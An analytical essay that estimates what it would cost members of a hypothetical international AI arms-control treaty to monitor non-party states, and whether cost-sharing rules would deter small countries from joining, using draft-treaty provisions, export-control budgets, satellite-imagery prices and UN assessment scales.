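# Who pays to monitor states outside an AI arms-control agreement, and why small countries hesitate to join

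## What an AI arms-control agreement would require and who would stay outside it

An AI arms-control agreement is a treaty in which states agree to limit their development of dangerous artificial intelligence and let other states verify that they comply. No such treaty is in force, though researchers have published draft texts and governments have started discussing parts of one. Most of the evidence on costs therefore comes from older treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. As with all of those treaties, some states would stay out of an AI treaty, its members would still need to know what those states were doing, and someone would have to pay for the monitoring.

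A state that has accepted the agreement's obligations is a party, or member. Any other state is a non-party, whether it has no data centres or is racing to build the banned systems. Monitoring means collecting information on what a state is doing, with or without its consent. Verification means using that information to judge whether a state is keeping a commitment it has made. Members can monitor a non-party, but strictly speaking they cannot verify its compliance, because it has made them no commitment.

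### Limits on computing power, chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. Scher and colleagues work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They want states to postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is still a good example because it includes numerical limits and a governing structure, and a treaty with milder aims would need many of the same provisions.

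AI systems improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. If a treaty restricted only one of these, progress would continue through the other, so Scher and colleagues propose restricting both.

Computing power is the easier of the two to police because training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips (processors specialised for training or running AI models), and very few companies can make them. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's companion post on countries outside the agreement, American firms, mostly Nvidia, design most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of them, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three Korean and American companies dominate memory production.

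The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications, on decimal numbers. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both.

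Chips differ in speed, so the draft counts them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and one H100-equivalent is any quantity of other chips with the same computing capacity. Members could not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory could afford. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so sixteen running at half capacity would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. The owner of a cluster just under the limit could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would need years to break the ban.

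Members would have to find the chips before they could monitor them. Scher and colleagues list several ways to do this, including supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another member's request. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the hardware that can report what a chip is doing.

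Scher and colleagues are most apologetic about the research restrictions. They include them because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has historically fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the smallest clusters inspectors had to monitor would need to be a third as large each year to keep the same assurance. A threshold of 16 H100 chips would fall below a single chip within three years. A sudden advance could be worse, as there might be little warning. One estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. To detect banned research, members would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

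An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could add other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that few states have to agree to change the rules. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. It could change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous, subject to the Council's objection. A small country that joined would therefore accept limits that others could tighten.

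### How a state outside can undo what members give up

A country that stops at the limit gives up a lead, and it gains safety only if everyone else stops too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused as well, but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to reach the same point.

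A state outside the agreement can undermine it without joining a race to superintelligence. The MIRI team describes members secretly moving forbidden research to an unmonitored country, and researchers emigrating to escape the restrictions. Scientists in a non-party could also keep improving algorithms and hardware, so members would have to look for smaller clusters (though the team thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way). Firms in non-parties could sell cheaper AI services because they have no compliance costs, and firms facing those costs would then lobby their own governments to stay out. If members come to believe that an outsider is close to superintelligence and that they cannot stop it, those with chips may panic, abandon the agreement and race.

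The MIRI team's main proposal for dealing with countries outside the agreement is to deny them hardware. The team argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips already outside would wear out or become obsolete. That seems right as far as it goes, but some non-parties would still cost much more to monitor than others. A non-party with no chips and no way to get them needs only occasional checks, while one with large data centres, cheap electricity and a relaxed attitude to foreign customers needs much closer monitoring, even if its own government has no interest in superintelligence.

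On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a repost of press coverage, lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries to which shipments now need a licence. Washington is worried about who rents the data centres in these countries.

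Scher and colleagues expect few states to stay out for long. They think a coalition led by the two AI powers could attract nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction reluctant states. Their forecast depends entirely on both powers being members from the start.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Neither power was close to that. The broadest public commitment came from 20 other countries, whose leaders and ministers signed a short statement with the President of the European Commission on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable general AI systems of the day. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting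 of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The statement includes the word "verification" but has no limit on training, no count of chips and no budget. Small states such as Iceland and Moldova signed it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), though others can still endorse it. The Netherlands is the only signatory among the places that hold the chip supply chain.

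After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. The two countries also planned a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents but not talks on comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

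The November talks proved him more or less right. Before them, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

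On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had changed, since VOA also reported that he had declared his country opposed to "any form of globalist regulation". The announcement did not yet contain anything that another state could check. At the end of the month, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance even with the military understanding.

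The steps taken since then have been domestic. On 3 December US officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, which does not bind any state, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

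Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition whose founding members include the United States and China, the two largest economies, with two of the largest intelligence services. The states outside it would mostly be minor players in AI. If a treaty instead grew out of the September statement alone, the United States and China would be its main non-parties, and its members would be trying to monitor the two states best able to hide things from them. Monitoring outsiders would then cost far more and be far less likely to work.

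### The claim that small countries will hesitate

In its post, the MIRI team argues that even non-parties that turn out to pose no threat "require costly monitoring", since members cannot know in advance that they are harmless. A state that joins takes on part of that cost, which gives it a reason to stay out. The burden is heaviest early on, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to watch them. The team thinks smaller countries are the most likely to hesitate, because the costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure.

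The team gives no figures for any of this and names no country that has refused a treaty for such a reason. The argument is plausible but needs testing.

Each member pays the most for monitoring when few states have joined. Suppose the world has N states, n of them have joined, watching each outsider costs c a year, and members split the bill equally. Each member then pays c(N − n)/n a year. If the world consists of the 193 members of the United Nations, each member pays about 18c in a coalition of 10, a little under 3c in a coalition of 50, and about 0.3c in a coalition of 150. The share falls steeply because every new member both helps pay the bill and leaves the list of outsiders. A small state that joined and paid nothing would still shorten that list, so it would save the others money, provided that inspecting it cost less than watching it from outside.

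But that result depends heavily on the formula's assumptions. Outsiders do not all cost the same to watch, for the reasons given above. Equal shares are also an odd way to fund a treaty. If members paid in proportion to national income, a country with a ten-thousandth of the coalition's income would pay a ten-thousandth of the bill, and the cost would be no larger relative to its economy than it was for the United States. The claim holds only if some of the cost is the same for every country regardless of size, such as the cost of building an intelligence service from nothing. It is unclear whether a small member would ever have to build one.

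The MIRI team partly answers its own worry. It expects the founding parties, including the United States and China, to do much of the early monitoring, when it costs most, and it wants wealthier parties to share costs with lower-income ones. If they did, the most expensive work would already be under way when a small country joined later. This remedy is available only if the coalition includes both powers.

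### Watching outsiders, being inspected, and paying dues

For this claim, a small state is one with a small economy and little or no capacity of its own to collect foreign intelligence. Singapore fits that description poorly because its economy is rich. The claim combines three separate parts of what membership would cost a small state.

The MIRI team has in mind the cost of monitoring states outside the agreement. Much of this monitoring would rely on what arms-control treaties call national technical means: satellites, signals interception and other remote collection that a state runs itself. The states that own these systems already pay for them and would use them to watch foreign data centres with or without a treaty. A member without satellites would pay for this work only if the treaty made it a common expense or required every member to contribute intelligence. But every country benefits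 from the monitoring, including those that never join. A small state might therefore stay out because it can have the protection free, and to outside observers this would look the same as being unable to pay.

Inspection creates work for the inspected state on its own territory. Under the draft, the state would have to find its chips, move any large cluster into a monitored facility, admit inspectors, pass laws against the banned research and make its researchers available for interview. Some of this work grows with the size of the AI industry, but even a country with very little to declare needs officials who know what to declare and how.

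Dues pay for the treaty's own staff, inspectors and equipment. An assessed contribution is the share of the common budget that a member must pay, and a voluntary contribution is any money, staff or equipment it gives on top. The scale of assessments lists each member's percentage of the budget, and treaty bodies usually adapt it from the United Nations scale. Some bodies reduce what poorer members owe. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, gives its poorer members partial relief from the cost of those inspections, an arrangement known as shielding.

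A country's only large cluster might be 40 H100s at a university, worth about $1.25 million at the 2025 price. If the country joined on the draft's terms, it would have to put the cluster under monitoring, host inspectors, find a few competent officials and pay its share under the scale of assessments. Joining would not give it any satellites. If it stayed out, it would pay nothing and host no inspectors, but the coalition's export controls would prevent it from replacing the chips when they wore out.

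## Estimating the cost of monitoring non-party states

Any estimate has to begin by sorting non-parties by their computing hardware, because the cost of monitoring depends on it. A country with 40 H100s at a university would be cheap to monitor from outside. Members would know from sales records that the chips had gone there, and would need to check occasionally that nobody had added to them or resold them. A country with a 400-megawatt data centre run by a foreign company would cost far more to monitor.

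### Four groups of non-parties

Most countries outside an agreement would have no significant stock of AI chips. Members would watch for chip imports, resale to other countries, and researchers who had left a member state to continue banned work. They could do nearly all of this from their own territory. If the main suppliers were members, export records would show where the chips went, and researchers' publications and changes of employer are usually public.

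People in these countries can also rent members' chips over the internet. Members can address this on their own territory by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues similarly in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that without a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something like it, Washington cannot know how China is using computing power.

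Some non-parties would host large data centres that belong to foreign companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranks DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, fifth among the world's known AI data centres, with 473 megawatts of IT power (the capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling). Members need to know how large such sites are, which chips they contain and who rents them. Satellites can help with the size. To learn about the chips and the renters, members can press the chips' owner if it is one of their own companies, and the host if it wants more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, describes American partnership deals of this kind with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in its *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. The deals include commitments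 on the security of advanced chips.

A few non-parties might be able to make AI chips, or the machines and materials that go into them. Members would then have to estimate production as well as imports. Chip factories are few and large, so they are easy to find, but their output is harder to judge from outside. One way to estimate it is to track a scarce input, such as the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if the Chinese firm Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. But this constraint is loosening. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable memory is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times Huawei's in 2028.

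The most expensive non-party to monitor is one that members suspect of running a prohibited project. They would have to track its known sites, electricity use, purchases and researchers at the same time, and its government would have strong reasons not to help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists on-site inspections and the continuous presence of inspectors among the methods that depend on access. Since a non-party has agreed to neither, members would have to rely on satellites, intercepted communications, trade records and people willing to talk.

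Those methods can still reveal a good deal about a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI reached these figures from satellite images, a model of cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip data, without inspecting the site.

### What the methods cost

Commercial satellite images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Malaysia covers about 330,000 square kilometres, so one complete set of images would cost about $5 million at $15 per square kilometre and $99 million at $300. The Federation considers imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Analysts do better to start with news reports, company announcements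 and free low-resolution images, and to buy detailed images only of likely sites.

Watching a known site costs much less. If each order covers 25 square kilometres, enough for a large campus and its surroundings, twelve images a year would cost between $4,500 and $90,000. Monthly images should be frequent enough during construction because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The Federation followed one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

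Epoch AI's satellite project is the closest existing model for the open-source part of the job. It looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type and size. They then work out IT power as follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

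The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts can infer the number of chips from the IT power and the models the owner was probably buying at the time.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the project began in November 2025 by covering 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later it covered 96 sites and an estimated 45% of capacity. The first 13 sites therefore averaged more than one percentage point each, and the next 83 only about a third of a point. The comparison is rough because world capacity also grew during the year, but it suggests that each gain in coverage takes more work than the last.

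There is little public evidence on staffing. In the acknowledgements of their documentation for an earlier Epoch AI dataset on clusters of AI chips, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues name 11 people who collected the data, but don't say how much time each spent on it. If 11 people worked full time on 96 sites, each would cover about nine. One analyst for every five to ten sites is a reasonable guess for a treaty body, which would have to check its findings more carefully than people compiling a public database do.

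The American export-control system gives firmer figures for staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $86 million and 247 posts for enforcement in the 2024 fiscal year, or about $350,000 per post, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement had $122 million and 299 posts that year. His testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), requested $301 million and 669 posts for the next year, or about $450,000 per post. These averages include equipment, travel and other running costs as well as pay.

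BIS also conducts end-use checks, in which an officer visits a foreign company to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the recipient is genuine. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them. The year before, BIS completed just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to a House bill reproduced by congress.wiki.

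Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS requested $19.5 million for overseas enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and wanted to raise the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. If that sum covered all 30, each officer would cost about $650,000 a year. The officers abroad carried out about 1,620 checks in 2025, or 135 each if there were 12 of them throughout the year. BIS had 25 posts abroad by 2026, and dividing the same checks among 25 officers gives 65 each. A check therefore costs somewhere between about $5,000 and $10,000. This estimate includes time officers spend on other duties, which makes it too high, but leaves out the analysts in Washington who choose which companies to visit.

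End-use checks cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to chips, but an officer cannot inspect a warehouse if the host government forbids it. Many non-parties would allow the visits because they want the goods, and BIS can deny export privileges after a failed or inconclusive check. The checks would be of little use in a state that has stopped trying to buy members' chips.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that inspecting advanced AI chips to verify an AI agreement would have a direct cost below, or roughly similar to, that of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections (with "roughly similar" meaning less than ten times as much). The calculation started from estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, far fewer of which would have had advanced AI chips. The result is reassuring about the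 general scale of the cost, but it covers inspections of states that have admitted inspectors, so it cannot be used as a figure for non-parties.

### A worked annual budget

Suppose 100 of the 193 members of the United Nations have joined the agreement, including the United States and China, and 93 have stayed out. Of those 93, 80 have no significant chips, 10 host foreign-owned data centres, two make chips or their inputs, and one is under suspicion. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can know the real ones before a treaty exists.

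Some of the cost, F, is fixed and would be the same whether three states stayed out or 93. Even if nearly every state had joined, members would need staff to follow chips through the supply chain and search the world for new sites. In the table below, each staff post costs $350,000 in the low case and $450,000 in the high case.

| Fixed cost (assumed size, low or high) | Low, $ million | High, $ million |
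|---|---|---|
| Following chips through the supply chain (50 or 150 posts) | 17.5 | 67.5 |
| Searching for new sites (20 or 40 posts) | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| Images for the search | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Premises and secure computing | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| **F** | **31.5** | **125.5** |

We put chip staffing at a sixth to half of BIS's 2026 enforcement posts because BIS also polices many other goods. The last two rows before the total are guesses.

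The rest of the cost depends on which states stay out of the agreement. The cost of monitoring one non-party state is written as c. In the next table, an end-use check costs $5,000 or $10,000, and an image costs $15 or $300 per square kilometre. Analysts order images of the suspected state weekly and of the other states monthly. The suspected state allows no end-use checks.

| Non-party (number) | Assumed work for each, low or high | c, $ million | Whole group, $ million |
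|---|---|---|---|
| No significant chips (80) | 0.1 or 0.5 posts; 2 or 10 checks | 0.045 to 0.325 | 3.6 to 26.0 |
| Host of foreign-owned data centres (10) | 1 or 4 posts; 25 or 150 checks; 5 or 20 sites | 0.5 to 5.1 | 5.0 to 51.0 |
| Maker of chips or their inputs (2) | 3 or 12 posts; 25 or 150 checks; 5 or 20 sites | 1.2 to 8.7 | 2.4 to 17.4 |
| Suspected of a prohibited project (1) | 10 or 50 posts; no checks; 10 or 20 sites | 3.7 to 30.3 | 3.7 to 30.3 |
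| **All 93** | | **average 0.16 to 1.3** | **14.7 to 124.7** |

The low figure of 25 checks is the average number BIS carried out per country in 2025. The high figure of 150 is a guess at how many a country with many data centres would need.

Adding F gives a total of about $46 million a year in the low case and $250 million in the high case. For comparison, BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million in 2026. The true figure could fall outside this range, because several staffing numbers are guesses and the low and high cases each push every guess in the same direction.

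Most of the cost is staff. Even at $300 per square kilometre, monthly images of all 20 sites in a host state cost $1.8 million a year, the same as the four analysts who study them. At $15 per square kilometre, the images cost $90,000 a year. In the high case, a coalition that negotiated a good bulk price for imagery would still have to find and pay several hundred skilled people.

The budget leaves out the satellites and listening stations that members' intelligence agencies already run, which would cost far more than everything in the tables. It also leaves out inspections of the members themselves and enforcement of the limits. Some members might recover part of their spending through penalties. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, more than twice its 2026 enforcement budget. However, that money does not belong to a treaty body, and a small state with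 no chip exporters could not expect any such income.

Adding a fixed cost F to the previous section's simple formula makes the total bill F + c(N − n), with N and n as before. If the number of states outside the agreement fell from 143 to 43 and the mix stayed the same, the bill would fall from $54 million to $38 million in the low case, and from $317 million to $183 million in the high case. A 70% fall in the number of outside states would therefore cut the bill by only 30% to 40%. The saving might be smaller in practice, because one suspected state costs as much to monitor as 80 or 90 states without chips, and the most expensive states could easily be the last to join.

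### What would raise or lower the bill

If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, smaller data centres will become worth watching. If the number of sites triples each time the minimum size worth watching falls to a third, one year of progress would triple the cost of analysts and images for the ten host states, adding about $7 million to the total in the low case and $72 million in the high case.

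Buying more satellite images would soon stop helping members, because the sites would be too small to pick out. Epoch AI is already less confident about finding data centres below 100 megawatts. By its figures, Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2, a newer American site in Memphis, has about 1,200. A 100-megawatt site could therefore contain between 48,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents, thousands of times the draft treaty's limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster.

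This is one reason to put more of the money into tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and the chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. They also warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so members might have to monitor fairly small data centres. The cost of tracking a chip does not depend on the size of the data centre it ends up in, but more efficient training would still make tracking more expensive, because members would have to account for small shipments they could once have ignored.

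Controlling the chip supply lowers the cost of monitoring. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation matters. In the worked budget, if five of the ten host states lost their chips and moved into the group of states without chips, members would save between $2 million and $24 million a year. The larger benefit would be that other states never acquired enough chips to need close monitoring. The full saving would come only as the chips already abroad wore out.

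Enforcing controls also takes staff, and that has become more expensive. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 while its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. Funding per post therefore grew by about 40%, before adjusting for inflation. The agents remain overstretched, averaging 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to BIS's 2026 budget request.

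None of these figures would hold if the United States or China stayed out of the agreement, because the coalition would also lose its records of many chip sales.

### How reliable detection would be

Members could be fairly sure of finding the largest data centres and much less sure about everything else. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates 45% coverage, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. A treaty body ought to do better, since Epoch AI does not try to list every site and has no access to members' export records. But most of the sites Epoch AI lists are in the United States, where companies need building and air-quality permits and local governments often publish the applications. Analysts would have fewer documents for many non-parties.

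Estimates of a known site's size are accurate enough to tell a university cluster from a major training centre. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it puts a site at 100 megawatts, the real figure is probably between about 70 and 140.

The size of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. The same chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, and Epoch AI says that outsiders often cannot tell who is using a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists adds that satellite images are better for following construction than work at a finished site. After a data centre opens, the images may show little except staff cars. Members would learn about a prohibited training run mainly from the cloud company, intelligence or someone who worked at the data centre.

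American experience with chip exports suggests that relying too heavily on checks is risky. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, though the case has not yet been proved. At the 2025 price of an H100, that sum would buy about 80,000 chips, with roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to Horinger. The real number of chips would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. BIS helped lead the investigation that found the alleged scheme. But if the charges are true, billions of dollars' worth of hardware left the United States under false pretences despite the largest programme of end-use checks that BIS has reported in recent years.

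Scher and Thiergart think verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice. They add that verification would take substantial political will and some participation from the countries being monitored, and most non-parties would have promised neither.

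## Calculating each member's share

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. Information about a state outside the agreement meets the first condition among members. Once a satellite has photographed a data centre in Johor Bahru and one team has counted the cooling units, 150 governments can read the result for little more than it cost to inform one. The information meets the second condition only if members choose to share it, since an intelligence agency can keep its pictures to itself. The safety that monitoring provides is much harder to withhold, even from states that never joined.

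Members would therefore waste money if each watched every outsider separately. Scher and colleagues accept some of this waste in their draft treaty, which commits the United States and China to independent verification with their own intelligence services, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Two complete systems would cost nearly twice as much as one, and a small member would have little reason to pay for the second.

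### Why the first members pay most

With one shared system, the total cost is F + c(N − n), as in the worked budget: a fixed cost F, plus c for each state outside the agreement. If a member's share of the budget is s, it pays:

bill = s × [F + c(N − n)]

The shares of all members add up to one.

Several inputs to the worked budget were guesses, and it left out the satellites. The last row of the table therefore uses prices that are probably too high, with F at $200 million and c at $2 million, both well above the budget's high case. This is a stricter test of the claim that cost puts small states off, because a state that can afford its share at these prices can also afford it at lower ones.

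| Inputs | Total with 10 members, $ million | Equal share, $ million | Total with 150 members, $ million | Equal share, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, low case | 60 | 6.0 | 38 | 0.3 |
| Budget, high case | 371 | 37.1 | 183 | 1.2 |
| Assumed: F = 200, c = 2 | 566 | 56.6 | 286 | 1.9 |

In the last row, ten members watch 183 outsiders, which costs 200 + (2 × 183) = $566 million. With 150 members, watching the remaining 43 outsiders costs 200 + (2 × 43) = $286 million. The total roughly halves, but each member's share falls to a thirtieth of what it was, mostly because more members split the cost. If the total had stayed at $566 million, 150 members would still have paid only $3.8 million each.

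An equal share can also be written as (F + cN)/n − c, which at the assumed prices is 586/n − 2 in millions of dollars. The eleventh member would pay $51 million a year when it joined, and the 150th would pay $1.9 million for the same information. Suppose the coalition grew by 14 states a year, from 10 members to 150. A founder would pay $129 million over those eleven annual bills, $92 million of it in the first three years. A small state that expected the coalition to grow would therefore have reason to let others join first, and if enough states reasoned this way, the coalition would not grow. This is the most convincing argument that small countries will hesitate, and it depends on members paying equal shares.

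Existing members also lose interest in recruiting as the coalition grows. A new member that pays an equal share saves each existing member $5.3 million a year when there are ten of them, but only about $26,000 a year when there are 150.

### What a small state would pay under four rules

The next table applies four rules at the assumed prices. The first two rows also give the bill as a percentage of a $10 billion economy.

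| Rule | 10 members | 150 members |
|---|---|---|
| Every member monitors alone | $566 million (5.7%) | $286 million (2.9%) |
| Equal shares | $56.6 million (0.6%) | $1.9 million (0.02%) |
| UN-type scale, at a rate of 0.01% | $56,600 | $28,600 |
| UN-type scale, at the minimum of 0.001% | $5,660 | $2,860 |
| Founders pay all | nothing for later members | nothing for later members |

A small state could not afford to do the monitoring by itself. The fixed part alone, $200 million, is 2% of a $10 billion economy, the same share that many countries spend on their armed forces. Even if ten members split the full cost at the budget's low prices, each would pay $60 million, or 0.6% of such an economy. If joining meant building this capacity, the MIRI team would be right about small countries. But a state that built it would mostly be paying for information that other members already had.

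Equal shares are bearable only in a large coalition. For a $10 billion economy, the bill falls below 0.1% of national income once there are 49 members. For a $1 billion economy, it never does. Even if all 193 states joined and there were no outsiders left to monitor, each member would owe F/193, or a little over $1 million, which is still more than 0.1% of that economy's income.

The UN scale is based on ability to pay. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets every member's percentage for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts from gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, and makes allowances for foreign debt and low income per head. If a country's income per head is below the world average, the Assembly disregards a share of its income equal to 80% of the percentage gap, so a country at half the world average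 has 40% of its income left out.

The Assembly then applies three limits. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%. Twenty-eight states pay the minimum, including Belize, Tonga and Sierra Leone, and about 90 pay 0.01% or less. A country with a $10 billion economy accounts for about 0.009% of a world economy of roughly $110 trillion, so it would normally pay close to 0.01%, or less if its people were poor.

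The minimum rate makes some of the smallest states pay more than their income would justify. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) found that the minimum raised the rates of 14 states, using income data for 2017 to 2022. The 22% ceiling benefited only the United States. Most countries above the income threshold pay about 30% more than their share of world income, so small states that are not poor also tend to pay extra. But the sums are tiny for states at the minimum, which each owed $31,509 towards the UN's regular budget for 2024. At the same rate, each would owe less than a fifth of that towards a $566 million monitoring budget.

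The choice between equal shares and a UN-type scale would matter far more to large countries than to small ones. With 150 members, an equal share is 0.667% of the budget, and only 22 states have UN rates higher than that. Singapore, which is rich but small, has a UN rate of 0.479% and would pay about $1.4 million a year on the UN scale, compared with $1.9 million under equal shares.

### What happens to the scale when states are missing

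UN assessment rates add up to 100% only if every UN member pays. A treaty body with fewer members has to raise these rates, and its method determines how much of the missing money small states pay. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) has to do this because its 173 members do not include the United States, Britain, France or Canada. In UNIDO's *Scale of assessments for the fiscal period 2026–2027* (2025), the members' UN rates add up to only 62.491%. The secretariat holds China at the 22% ceiling, leaves 27 states at the 0.001% minimum, keeps the least developed countries at or below 0.01%, and multiplies everyone else's rate by about 1.838. Germany's share rises from 5.7% to 10.5%, and Moldova's from 0.006% to 0.011%.

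A new AI treaty would have a bigger gap to fill. Suppose its first ten members were the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, South Korea, the Netherlands, Iceland and Moldova. Their UN rates total about 66%. Under UNIDO's method, the United States and China would each pay 22%, and the other eight would cover the remaining 56% by paying about 2.3 times their UN rates. Moldova would owe 0.014% of $566 million, or about $79,000 a year, and Iceland about $459,000. If all ten split the bill equally, each would owe $56.6 million.

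Without the ceiling, Moldova would pay about $51,000, so capping the two largest economies raises its bill by about half. If the United States and China were not members, Moldova's percentage would roughly double again, to 0.029% of a much larger total.

Moldova would still pay more if it joined early. Once there were 150 members, including most of the large economies, it would owe about $17,000. Waiting until then would save it about $62,000 a year, compared with nearly $55 million under equal shares. A saving that small would lead few governments to delay a treaty they wanted.

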